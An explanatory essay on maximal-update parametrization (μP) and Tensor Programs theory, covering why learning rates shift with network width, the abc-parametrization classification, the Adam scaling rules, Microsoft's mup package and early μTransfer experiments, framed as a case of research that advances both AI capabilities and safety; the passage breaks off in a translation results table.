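# Maximal-update parametrization in industry: a dual-use case from deep learning theory

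## Why large models are hard to tune, and what dual use means

Maximal-update parametrization, usually written μP, is a rule for setting a neural network's starting weights and learning rates so that the settings that work best on a small network also work on a much larger one. It came out of Tensor Programs, a mathematical theory of infinitely wide networks that Greg Yang developed at Microsoft Research, and AI companies adopted it for training large language models. Few pieces of abstract deep learning theory have been put to such practical use. AI safety researchers disagree about what this implies. Many of them hope that this kind of theory will make neural networks easier to understand and therefore easier to control, but its best-known product so far is a cheaper way to train large ones well.

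### What happens in training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An input goes through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, width mainly means the length of the vector that represents each token (a word or piece of a word).

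Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into four parts: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. The task supplies a loss, a single number for how badly the network does on the data. A language model has a high loss when it gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. In its simplest form the learning rule is

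θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets how far. If it is too small, training wastes computing on tiny steps. If it is too large, each step overshoots, and the loss can shoot up and never come back down.

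The optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the formula above to a small random batch of examples at a time. Adam, which language model developers have mostly preferred, also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and uses them to give each weight its own step size.

The weights also need starting values. Initialization draws them at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. The width of that curve, the learning rate and the batch size are hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose before training and that the network does not learn from data. People may only discover a bad choice after using much of the computing budget.

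Researchers count that budget in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication. Where a developer has not published a figure, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token on the way forward through the network, and four more to compute the gradients on the way back. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each. By this formula, the smallest, with 125 million parameters, took about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOPs, and the largest, with 175 billion, took about 3.2 × 10^23, or 1,400 times as many.

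### A run nobody can afford to repeat

Developers usually choose a hyperparameter with a sweep, in which they train the same network several times with different values and keep the best. Testing ten learning rates takes ten training runs. Settings also interact, so a careful developer varies them together, and trying five values for each of three hyperparameters takes 125 runs. This is feasible for the smallest GPT-3 model, since all 125 runs would use about 9 per cent of the computing that went into training the largest model once. The same sweep on the largest model would take 125 times the computing of its single training run, which is infeasible.

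Tuning the largest models at full size could cost billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* converts FLOPs into dollars by dividing them by the number of operations a chip delivers in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rental price. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of mid-2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. If chips have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the figure in Epoch's formula, and we assume for illustration that they run at 40 per cent of that peak and rent for $2 an hour, one such run costs about $700 million. A modest sweep of ten learning rates would then cost about $7 billion.

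To save compute, some developers guessed settings from small models, and others copied those of an earlier model of about the same size. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes this copying in a guide to μP written with the chip company Cerebras. Copying repeats the earlier team's mistakes, and it doesn't help with a new architecture or optimizer, which has no predecessor to copy. It also biases research towards old designs, because a new idea tested with settings that suit its rival can lose for that reason alone. EleutherAI calls this the "parameterization lottery".

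### The best learning rate moves

Under the usual rules, tuning a small model and copying its best settings to a large one fails. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) showed how badly in *Tensor Programs V*, using a deliberately simple experiment. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of deep network, with two hidden layers between input and output. They used SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and made 20 passes through the data, which was more than enough for training to settle. The network used the standard parametrization (SP), the default rule in common software for how initialization and learning rates depend on width. They varied the width from 256 to 8,192 units, which takes the network from under a million weights to about 92 million, and tested a range of learning rates at each width.

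The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between the narrowest network and the widest. A developer who tuned the narrowest network and copied its learning rate to the widest would have got very poor results or a run that diverged.

Yang, Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Transformers trained with Adam on a small set of Wikipedia text. Under SP, wider networks did not always do better than narrower ones. The widest did worse than a μP network of equal width even when each used its own best learning rate, so the learning rate was not the only problem.

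This happens because the sums in a network grow with width at different rates before and during training. The output of the MLP's last layer is a sum of n terms, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ, where n is the width, the h's are the activities of the hidden units and the w's are the weights. At the start, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only like the square root of n. SP compensates for this growth by drawing smaller initial weights in wider layers. One step of SGD then changes each weight in proportion to the activity of its own unit, so the output for that same input changes by an amount proportional to η(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²), where η is the learning rate. Every term in this sum is positive, so nothing cancels and the sum grows in proportion to n. SP doesn't compensate for this, because its default learning rate doesn't depend on width. Going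 from 256 units to 8,192 therefore makes a step at the same learning rate change the output 32 times as much.

This would suggest cutting the learning rate 32-fold, but the experiment called for a cut of about tenfold. The layers probably need different corrections, so no single learning rate suits them all. That would also explain why the wide transformers still lagged after tuning. μP gives each kind of layer its own rule for scaling with width, so the best overall learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows.

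EleutherAI trained small two-layer language models of several widths for ten steps under standard parametrization (SP) and recorded the average size of their activations. At every step after the first, this average increased in proportion to model width.

Developers of large models had encountered the shift for years without a theory to explain it. The learning rates that Brown and colleagues published for GPT-3 fall steadily with model size. The last column below shows what those rates would have been if the smallest model's rate had been scaled in inverse proportion to width.

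| GPT-3 version | Width | Batch size (tokens) | Learning rate used (×10⁻⁴) | If proportional to 1/width (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 768 | 0.5M | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 760M | 1,536 | 0.5M | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.3B | 2,048 | 1M | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 6.7B | 4,096 | 2M | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 175B | 12,288 | 3.2M | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The match is fairly close, and EleutherAI found much the same pattern when it compared GPT-3 with other well-known models, including LLaMA, Gopher and Chinchilla. Through expensive trial and error, the teams behind these models had arrived at roughly the scaling that μP prescribes for most of a transformer's weights. The biggest models deviate from this scaling, and EleutherAI suggests that their developers could not afford to tune them properly. That may be right, but the GPT-3 figures are not enough to tell, because depth rose from 12 layers to 96 along with width, and batch size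 grew more than sixfold. Simon and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that Adam's learning rate should rise with the square root of the batch size, which alone would more than account for the gap in the last row.

### Dual use and capabilities externalities

A method that removes guesswork from training large models is useful to anyone who trains them. Whether this is good depends on whether one wants larger and better models sooner. Safety researchers have two terms for discussing this issue.

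"Dual use" has several meanings. In arms control, it describes technology that can itself serve peaceful or destructive ends, as nuclear technology can produce electricity or bombs. Some writing on AI keeps that meaning. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a 2026 position paper, warns that governments could use methods for controlling a model's answers for censorship. But as the LessWrong post *Some background for reasoning about dual use alignment* points out, people who work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers or users intend) often call research dual use when it advances both alignment and capabilities. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers worked on it as an alignment method,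 but it also made language models far better products.

The dispute over μP concerns dual use in this alignment-and-capabilities sense. A formula for learning rates is nobody's weapon.

The same post proposes a stricter test, which is whether a technology is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. On that view, whether a piece of research is helpful or harmful depends on who else is working on what, and on what they will build next. This test is harder to apply, but it addresses the more important question.

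The second term is "capabilities externality", a rise in general capability that is a side effect of work done for another purpose. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) imagine a researcher who sets out to improve some measure of safety. The new model may improve only on that measure, or it may also become more capable in general. A more capable model can avoid some accidents and cause others, so Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat capability as bad in itself. They argue that a better safety score proves little about overall safety if capability rose along with it. They ask researchers to measure both, for instance by reporting how a method affects the detection of unusual inputs and ordinary image recognition accuracy, and to aim for work that improves the balance between safety and capability.

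Ren and colleagues supported that advice with measurements. They compared chat models' scores on popular safety tests with the same models' scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions often used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation with general capability was 78.7 per cent. Better-trained models tend to score higher on such a test, and μP improves training, so higher scores would be weak evidence that μP had helped safety. Convincing evidence would have to show what Ren and colleagues call differential safety progress, meaning improvements that raise safety disproportionately compared with everything else.

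μP fits these definitions a little awkwardly, since its inventors were not doing safety research. The link runs through the wider project of explaining deep learning. Simon and colleagues give scientific, practical and safety-related reasons for pursuing such a theory, and they list the transfer of hyperparameters from small models to large ones among the practical benefits it has already delivered. The safety benefits are mostly still to come: clearer descriptions for regulators to work with, and firmer foundations for research into what goes on inside trained networks. Richard Ngo, in *Defining alignment research* (2024), also wants a principled science of deep learning for the sake of safety, but expects that most work on understanding optimizers will mainly help people design better optimizers. A respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about priorities in AI reliability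 and security, had a similar worry about research that predicts how abilities emerge as models grow: the capability advances it enabled could cancel out its benefits for safety.

The case therefore depends on two quantities. The first is how much μP advanced AI capabilities compared with what developers would have managed without it. This can be measured in effective compute, the extra computing that would have brought the same improvement under the old method, and then converted into time. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a 20 per cent gain in effective compute equals about six weeks of growth, and a doubling equals about five months.

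The other quantity is how much μP, or the theory behind it, has helped anyone make AI systems safer. There is no unit for measuring this, so the evidence has to come from particular cases in which safety researchers used the theory to learn or do something they otherwise could not.

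## 2016–2020: from infinitely wide networks to a scaling rule

The theory behind μP grew out of attempts to work out how a neural network behaves as its layers become infinitely wide. Nobody can build such a network, but taking a quantity to infinity often simplifies the mathematics. Simon and colleagues compare the approach to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive by assuming infinitely many particles, yet it describes real volumes of gas well. A layer with thousands of units may likewise be easier to describe as a population than unit by unit.

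One small network is enough to follow most of the history. It takes a single number x, feeds it to n hidden units and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = v₁φ(u₁x) + v₂φ(u₂x) + … + vₙφ(uₙx)

Here n is the width, uᵢ is the weight into unit i, vᵢ is the weight out of it, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. The values φ(uᵢx) are the network's features, its internal description of the input.

### Random networks

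Radford Neal studied networks of this kind in 1994, before any training. Draw each u from a bell curve of fixed spread and each v from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Then f(x) is a sum of n independent random terms, and by the central limit theorem such a sum approaches a bell curve as n grows. The outputs for several inputs do so jointly, which makes f a Gaussian process: a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. All that survives of the network is a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together:

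K(x, x′) = the average of φ(ux)φ(ux′) over random u

Anyone who can calculate K can do statistics with the infinite network without building it.

Neal's network had one hidden layer. In 2016 Ben Poole and colleagues, several of them at Google Brain, followed signals through random networks with many layers. If the weights in each layer have variance σ²/n and there are no biases, the typical squared size q of the signal changes from one layer to the next by the rule

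q(next) = σ² × the average of φ(√q · z)²

where z is a draw from a standard bell curve. A similar rule tracks how alike two inputs remain. When σ is small, different inputs become more and more alike with depth until the network's output barely depends on which one went in. When σ is large, two almost identical inputs end up looking unrelated. Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues at Google Brain then showed that gradients fade in the first case and explode in the second, so very deep networks train well only if their weights start near the boundary. Here infinite-width theory was already giving practical advice about a hyperparameter, the initialization. Greg Yang worked with Schoenholz on the same analysis for other architectures in 2017, two years before the first Tensor Programs paper.

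### Two ways to train an infinite network

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler took the step from random networks to trained ones in 2018. In their parametrization every u and v starts with a spread of 1, and a factor of 1/√n stands in front of the sum:

f(x) = (1/√n) × [v₁φ(u₁x) + … + vₙφ(uₙx)]

One step of SGD on an input x₀ changes uᵢ by −ηχx₀vᵢφ′(uᵢx₀)/√n, where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. The size of χ does not depend on width, so each weight uᵢ, and therefore each feature, changes by an amount of order 1/√n. This is about a hundredth at a width of 10,000 and zero in the infinite-width limit.

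The output changes all the same. Feature i moves in proportion to vᵢ/√n, and the output multiplies that movement by vᵢ/√n again, so the unit contributes something proportional to vᵢ²/n. These contributions are tiny, but for the input being trained they all have the same sign, and there are n of them. They add up to a change that does not depend on n. Changes to the v's have an effect of the same order, and in the limit the whole of training reduces to a single rule:

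f(x) ← f(x) − ηχK(x, x₀)

K is now the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Because the NTK stays constant during training, theorists can often solve the equations outright, and they used it to settle several old questions about why large networks train at all.

In the NTK limit, however, the network's features stay as random initialization set them, and training only learns how to combine them. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called this a fatal weakness of the NTK as a model of real networks. Their argument rests on pretraining, in which developers train a network on one large body of data and then reuse its features for other tasks. In the simplest form of reuse, a developer discards the last layer and trains a new one on top of the old features. Pretraining does not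 help here if it leaves those features unchanged. Yang and Hu proved that, in the NTK limit, a pretrained network is also no better than a random one as a starting point for retraining the whole network.

Also in 2018, four groups found a different limit for networks with one hidden layer. In this mean-field limit, the factor in front of the sum is 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the learning rate is ηn instead of η. The gradient for each u is smaller by a factor of √n than before, but the learning rate is larger by a factor of n. One step now moves uᵢ by −ηχx₀vᵢφ′(uᵢx₀), which does not depend on n, so the features move noticeably however wide the network is. The output starts at zero, because an average of infinitely many random terms of mixed sign is zero, and it grows as the terms stop cancelling.

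The same contrast appears in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the multiplier on the output was 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that mattered. When it was 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved, which Chizat's group called "lazy" training.

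Yang and Hu tested the consequences on real data with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. A good set of vectors can answer analogies such as "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?" On a collection of Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 71,000 words, the NTK limit scored almost zero, since its answers amount to random picks from the vocabulary. Feature-learning networks answered 41.6 per cent correctly at a width of 256 units, 42.6 per cent at 1,024 units, and 43.3 per cent at infinite width. These were linear networks with a single hidden layer, so the results reveal little about how a large language model would behave. They do show that whether an infinitely wide network learns anything worth reusing can depend on the choice between 1/√n and 1/n.

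Deep networks were harder. If every layer is given a factor of 1/n, a unit in the middle of the network adds up n random terms of size about 1/n, which mostly cancel and leave a signal of order 1/√n. This signal shrinks toward zero as n grows, and under ordinary conditions training never starts. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) showed that a suitable first gradient step can get training started, after which every layer learns features. But in 2020 nobody had a general method for determining which scalings let a deep network learn features.

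### Tensor Programs

Yang's Tensor Programs defines a tensor program as a list of calculations built from three operations. The first multiplies a vector of length n by a random n × n matrix or its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). The second applies a function entry by entry to one or more vectors. The third averages a vector's n entries into a single number. These operations can express a forward pass through almost any network, the backward pass that computes the gradients, and the weight updates that follow, for any number of training steps.

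The Master Theorem describes the limit of such a program as n grows. In this limit, the entries of each vector behave like independent draws from a single probability distribution, and each average converges to a fixed number. The theorem gives rules for computing these distributions one line of the program at a time. To find the infinite-width limit of a training procedure, one writes it as a tensor program and applies the rules mechanically.

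The rule for multiplying by a matrix takes the most care, because training sends signals forward through a random matrix W and gradients back through its transpose, Wᵀ. After one update, the signals depend on Wᵀz for some gradient vector z, and the next forward pass multiplies by W again, giving WWᵀz. The i-th entry of WWᵀz contains zᵢ multiplied by the sum of the squares of row i of W. Those n squares average 1/n each, so their sum is close to 1, and WWᵀz is approximately z plus bell-curve noise. Central-limit reasoning that treated W and Wᵀ as unrelated would predict only the noise, and the error would carry into every later step.

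The first three papers in the series, from 2019 and 2020, built up this machinery. They showed that randomly initialized networks of practically any architecture become Gaussian processes and have an NTK, and they showed how to handle a matrix and its transpose together. The fourth paper, *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, uses this groundwork for a theory of feature learning, which according to Yang and Hu was the original motivation for the series.

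The small network from the start of this section gives an idea of what one can calculate. Let φ do nothing, so that f is linear, and use the mean-field scaling. After any number of steps, each unit's two weights are then mixtures of its own two starting weights, and the mixture is the same for every unit:

v = A·v(start) + B·u(start)  and  u = C·v(start) + D·u(start)

In the infinitely wide network, four numbers replace the infinitely many weights, and the output is f(x) = (AC + BD)x. Training begins with A = D = 1 and B = C = 0. Each step subtracts ηχx₀ times (C, D) from (A, B), and ηχx₀ times the old (A, B) from (C, D), where η is the learning rate, x₀ is the training input and χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For example, with an input of 1, a target of 1, a squared-error loss whose slope is f − 1, and η = 0.25, the output goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.77 and 0.91 in three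 steps.

Such calculations are rarely this easy. Even when φ is a simple polynomial, the expressions double in degree with every step, so the computation needed for an exact answer becomes very large after a handful of steps. Yang and Hu therefore used linear networks for their tests on real data. For large models, the theory was useful because it described which quantities grow, shrink or stay constant as width increases.

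### Sorting the parametrizations

Yang and Hu used this to classify a whole family of rules, which they called abc-parametrizations. The letters stand for three exponents:

- a weight matrix W in the network equals n^(−a) · w, where w holds the numbers that training adjusts;
- w starts with a standard deviation of n^(−b);
- the learning rate is η · n^(−c), where η does not depend on width.

Each layer has its own a and b, but all layers share c. The multiplier n^(−a) scales a layer's initial weights, which changing the initialization could also do, but it affects learning too, because it scales both the gradient for w and the effect of the resulting change in w. A multiplier therefore in effect gives a layer its own learning rate. Raising a by some amount in every layer, lowering b by the same amount and lowering c by twice as much gives the same network at every training step.

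Yang and Hu call a choice of exponents unstable if it makes activations or outputs blow up with width, and trivial if the network's output never changes in the infinite-width limit. They proved that every stable, nontrivial abc-parametrization either learns features in this limit or trains in the kernel regime, but not both, a result they call the Dynamical Dichotomy. In the kernel regime, the output follows an update rule with a fixed kernel, as it does with the NTK.

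The dichotomy is not true by definition, because one half describes how the features move and the other describes the rule by which the output changes. The theorem excludes anything in between, such as a limit with fixed features whose output follows a more complicated rule. The proof covers plain multilayer networks with particular smooth nonlinear functions, trained by SGD for a fixed number of steps as width goes to infinity. The dichotomy fails for a linear network in which only the first layer trains. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the dichotomy to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, with a nonlinear version of the kernel regime as one of the two cases.

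Which side a parametrization falls on depends on simple arithmetic with the exponents. One update to layer l changes the signal leaving that layer by an amount of order n^(−r), where

r = g + c + 2a − 1

and the final −1 drops out for the input layer. Each term has a plain meaning. The gradient that reaches the layer has size n^(−g), which depends on how large the output weights are. The learning rate contributes c, and the multiplier counts twice for the reason just given. The −1 is there because a unit in the middle of the network adds up n changes that all push in the same direction, whereas the number of inputs to the first layer does not grow with width. If r is zero, the layer's learning has a visible effect at any width. If r is positive, the effect fades as the network widens, and if r is negative, it blows up.

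| Parametrization | Input layer: a, b | Hidden layers: a, b | Output layer: a, b | c | r for input layer | r for hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, learning rate cut by 1/n | 0, 0 | 0, ½ | 0, ½ | 1 | 3/2 | ½ |
| Neural tangent | 0, 0 | ½, 0 | ½, 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| μP | −½, ½ | 0, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row was unwelcome for practitioners because common software uses the standard parametrization (SP) by default. SP needs a learning rate that shrinks like 1/n to remain stable, and with that learning rate it falls into the kernel regime, so its infinite-width limit learns no features. Real networks under SP do learn features because their width is finite, but they lose something as they get wider.

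Yang and Hu's fix makes two changes. The first divides the output by √n, which allows a learning rate that does not depend on width. This alone makes r zero for the hidden layers, but the input layer still has r = 1, so in a very wide network it stays at its random starting point. In a language model, the input layer holds the word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, and these should not stay random. The second change multiplies the input weights by √n and shrinks their initial values to match. This leaves the initial signal unchanged but gives the gradient step n times the effect, so r is zero for the input layer too.

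μP is "maximal" in that each layer's weights move as much as they can without making anything diverge. Yang and Hu proved that it is the only stable abc-parametrization in which this is true of every layer and the initial output weights also pass on as much of the change in features as stability allows. Other feature-learning parametrizations leave some weights effectively frozen or ineffective in the infinite-width limit. For a network with one hidden layer, μP is the same as the mean-field parametrization of 2018.

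Someone would probably have worked out the correct scaling before long without Tensor Programs, which matters for any estimate of how much the theory sped things up. Simon and colleagues credit both Mario Geiger and colleagues, in 2020, and Yang and Hu with extending the mean-field idea to networks of any depth. Eugene Golikov also published a classification of parametrizations for one hidden layer in 2020. Yang developed the general recipe, which covers almost any architecture.

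Yang and Hu did not present μP as a tuning method. Their list of contributions covers the classification, the limits and the experiments on feature learning. But they also trained networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest usable learning rate fell like 1/width under SP and stayed constant under μP. In hindsight, their plot of this result contains most of the practical idea, although it shows the largest learning rate that works, and the goal of tuning is to find the best one.

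### One step of training, worked through

*Tensor Programs V* illustrates the difference between SP and μP with the linear version of the small network. Its weights form two vectors of length n, U and V, so that f(x) = VᵀUx, where VᵀU is the sum v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ. Under SP, the entries of U start with variance 1 and those of V with variance 1/n.

The gradient for V is proportional to U, and the gradient for U is proportional to V. One step of SGD with a learning rate of 1 therefore replaces V by V + θU and U by U + θV, where θ is a number that depends on the training example and the loss but not on the width. Multiplying out the new output gives four terms:

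f(x) = (VᵀU + θUᵀU + θVᵀV + θ²UᵀV)x

Under μP the entries of V start with variance 1/n² instead, the learning rate for V is 1/n, and the learning rate for U is n. The same four terms appear with different factors:

f(x) = (VᵀU + (θ/n)UᵀU + θnVᵀV + θ²UᵀV)x

| Source of the term | Size under SP | Size under μP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | about 1 | about 1/√n |
| Change in V | θn | θ |
| Change in U | θ | θ |
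| Both changes together | about θ² | about θ²/√n |

UᵀU is a sum of n squares and is close to n, so it grows with width, and SP does not correct for this growth. With θ = 0.1 and x = 1, one step under SP moves the output by about 26 at a width of 256 and by about 410 at a width of 4,096. Under μP, it moves the output by about 2θ = 0.2 at either width. In the four-number calculation above, θ was 0.25, so the first step likewise took the output to 2θ = 0.5.

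The table also shows why dividing SP's single learning rate by n is a poor fix. The change in V would then contribute θ, as it should, but the change in U would contribute only θ/n. The output would stay stable as the network widened, but training the input weights would have less and less effect on it.

### Why updates and random weights scale differently

The contrast in the last example, which had only vectors of weights, also holds for the n × n matrices in a real network's hidden layers. Sums over random starting weights grow like √n, so these weights must be about 1/√n in size to keep a unit's total near 1. Sums over learned changes grow like n, even for inputs other than the one just trained on, because later signals resemble earlier ones. The changes must therefore be about 1/n in size. At a width of 4,096, a typical starting weight is about 1/64 and a typical change is about 1/4,096.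 A typical weight moves by less than 2 per cent, yet together the changes affect the unit as much as the starting weights do.

No single factor can serve for both, and so μP scales initialization and learning rates separately.

The same reasoning applies to attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much one token draws on another. Attention compares two vectors of length d, called a query and a key, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Transformers usually divide this sum by √d, which is right for unrelated random vectors, as queries and keys are at the start of training. Training makes them correlated, and the sum then grows in proportion to d, so μP divides by d instead.

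### The rules for Adam

The 2020 paper covered only SGD. *Tensor Programs V* derived the rules for Adam, which language model developers needed. The derivation is short because Adam rescales each gradient by its own recent size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of the raw gradient. A hidden or output unit adds up n such movements in the same direction, so its learning rate must shrink like 1/n. The task fixes the number of inputs to the first layer (for a language model, the vocabulary size), so the learning rate there can stay the same.

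| Part of the network | Initial standard deviation | Adam learning rate | Going from width 256 to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and biases | constant | constant | no change |
| Hidden weights | proportional to 1/√n | proportional to 1/n | deviation ÷ 4, learning rate ÷ 16 |
| Output weights | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n | deviation ÷ 16, learning rate ÷ 16 |
| Attention scores | – | – | divisor × 16 if heads widen by the same factor |

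Suppose a developer finds that 0.004 is the best learning rate for a model of width 256. At width 4,096, μP keeps the learning rate at 0.004 for the embeddings and lowers it to 0.00025 for the hidden and output weights. SP would leave every learning rate at 0.004, divide the standard deviation of the output weights by only 4, and multiply the attention divisor by only 4.

Only ratios of widths matter, because μP determines how settings change with width but doesn't set their values at any one width. Developers can choose a base width at which μP and SP coincide, keep their existing settings there, and apply the ratios as they scale up. The rules can also be written in several equivalent ways. One version keeps the initialization and learning rate of the output weights the same at every width and divides the network's final output by n instead. This version suits the many language models that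 use one matrix for both their input and output embeddings, since a single matrix cannot follow two different rules.

### From a shared limit to shared settings

The claim that the best learning rate for a small model is also best for a large one needs a further argument, which *Tensor Programs V* makes by analogy with the central limit theorem. Suppose we add n independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, multiply the sum by c, and choose c to get the best average value of a score that depends on the result. The sum has a standard deviation of √n, so the best c shrinks as n grows, and a value tuned at one n is wrong at another.

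We can instead write c = α/√n and tune α. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the rescaled sum approaches a bell curve with standard deviation α as n grows. The average score therefore approaches a fixed function of α, and in ordinary cases the best α approaches a fixed value. If the best α is 2 at n = 100, it will be close to 2 at n = 10,000, even though the best c falls from 0.2 to about 0.02.

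In the analogy, the random numbers are the network's initial weights, c is a hyperparameter such as the learning rate, and the score is the trained network's performance. Tuning under SP is like tuning c, and tuning under μP is like tuning α. If wide μP networks all approximate the same infinite network, their performance should depend on the learning rate in nearly the same way, so the best learning rate should be nearly the same for all of them. But all the hyperparameters have to scale correctly together. If the initialization scales wrongly, the best learning rate will drift to compensate.

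A shared limit is not enough by itself. SP with a learning rate proportional to 1/n also has a well-defined limit, but it is a kernel limit, and real networks that learn features do not behave like it. *Tensor Programs V* uses a similar argument against feature-learning parametrizations other than μP. If a layer is frozen in the limit, its learning rate has no effect there but does affect any real network, so a developer cannot use the limit to choose that rate. This is a good reason to prefer μP to the alternatives, but it does not establish that μP works at the widths people use.

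*Tensor Programs V* says that μP's defining property guarantees transfer in theory "for sufficiently large width", but the guarantee includes no estimate of how large the width must be. The underlying theorems also hold the number of training steps fixed while width goes to infinity, and practice looks more like the reverse. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 had a width of 4,096 and trained for about 150,000 steps, going by its published batch size and token count. According to Simon and colleagues, many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, but nobody has yet stated this belief precisely or proved it. They call it the "Discretization Hypothesis".

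*Tensor Programs V* itself points out a stranger gap in the argument. If a small network were close to the infinite limit in every respect, it would perform as well as a large one, and there would be no reason to train the large one. Tuning on a small model is therefore useful only if the best learning rate converges at much smaller widths than the loss does. The theory of 2020 did not explain why this would happen.

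## 2021–2022: the first tests at Microsoft and OpenAI

*Tensor Programs V* turned μP from a result about infinitely wide networks into a tuning method and tested it on models of practical size. Five of its ten authors worked at Microsoft and five at OpenAI. Joint first authors Greg Yang and Edward Hu had written the 2020 paper together. Nick Ryder, one of the OpenAI authors, had worked on GPT-3, and the team could use OpenAI's GPT-3 code and training data. They presented a first version at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2021 and released a fuller one in March 2022. The theory predicted transfer only between sufficiently wide networks, so the team had to test whether a width of a few hundred units was enough.

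### Tune a small model, train the large one once

The team called the method μTransfer. It has three steps:

1. Set up the large target model in μP.
2. Tune a smaller version of it, the proxy model, which is narrower and may also have fewer layers.
3. Copy the proxy's best hyperparameters to the target model.

The second step works with any ordinary search method. The team mostly used random search, which tries random combinations of settings from chosen ranges and keeps the best one. Besides the learning rate, they tuned the size of the initial weights and several multipliers, such as those on the attention scores and the network's output.

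In the team's first small experiments, an MLP that classified photographs had the same best learning rate under μP at a width of 128 as at 8,192. The team then trained two-layer transformers on Wikipedia text at widths from 128 to 4,096, varying one setting at a time. The best learning rate, output multiplier, initial weight size and schedule for changing the learning rate during training barely moved. As a rough guide, the team suggested that a proxy language model needs at least a width of 256, 4 layers, batches of 32 sequences, 128 tokens per sequence and 5,000 training steps.

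A search on a narrow network can still give misleading results. An untrained μP network's output is about 1/√n in size, which is negligible in a wide target but not in a narrow proxy. Starting the output weights at exactly zero removes this difference, and the team found it did no harm. They also found that very short query and key vectors made the proxy's results noisy, so they advised keeping these vectors at about 32 numbers while shrinking everything else.

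Researchers can also copy settings from a large model to a small one to debug training failures. When some transformers of width 8,192 failed partway through training, the team copied the settings of one to a model of width 256 and reproduced the failure. They traced it to exploding attention scores and later confirmed the same cause in the large model. In a separate project, a language model with 6 billion parameters kept failing under SP. A model with 100 million parameters reproduced the problem, and retuning the small model solved it.

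### The mup package

The rules of μP fit in a short table, but they are easy to get wrong in code because popular software assumes SP throughout. Microsoft therefore released mup, a free add-on to the PyTorch library. The code's catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms, *maximal update parametrization (µP)*, lists a creation date of 2 November 2021 and an MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

The user supplies a base model, a second model that differs from it in every dimension the user plans to scale, and the target model. mup compares the first two to find which dimensions grow with width and which, like the vocabulary, stay fixed. It then rescales the initial weights and learning rates according to the width ratios, so a model of the base size behaves exactly as it did before. The user still has to replace the output layer and change the attention divisor by hand.

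Microsoft's *Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) and Hyperparameter Transfer (μTransfer)*, the guide to the package, recommends a test called the coordinate check. The user trains models of several widths for a few steps and records the average size of each layer's activations. If these averages stay level as width increases, the code is probably right. If they grow or shrink towards zero, there is a bug, such as a dimension the user forgot to vary in the second model. The network's output and the attention scores are exceptions, since both may shrink with width at the very start of a correct run. EleutherAI's ten-step experiment, in which activations under SP grew in proportion to width, shows what a failed check looks like. The guide advises using a higher learning rate for the check than for real training, because it makes faults easier to see.

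A second warning sign is a training loss that gets worse as the model gets wider. Under μP, a wider model should do at least as well at every point in training.

### Translation, with equal budgets

The team ran its first realistic test on IWSLT14, a standard benchmark for translating German into English. The target was a transformer with 40 million parameters, and the proxy was a quarter as wide, with 4 million. They tuned the learning rate and two multipliers. With the compute needed for 5 trials on the target, they could run 64 on the proxy. Because a single random search can do well by luck, they repeated each search 25 times. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

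| Method | Trials per search | Lower quartile | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the target directly | 5 | 33.62 | 35.00 | 35.45 |
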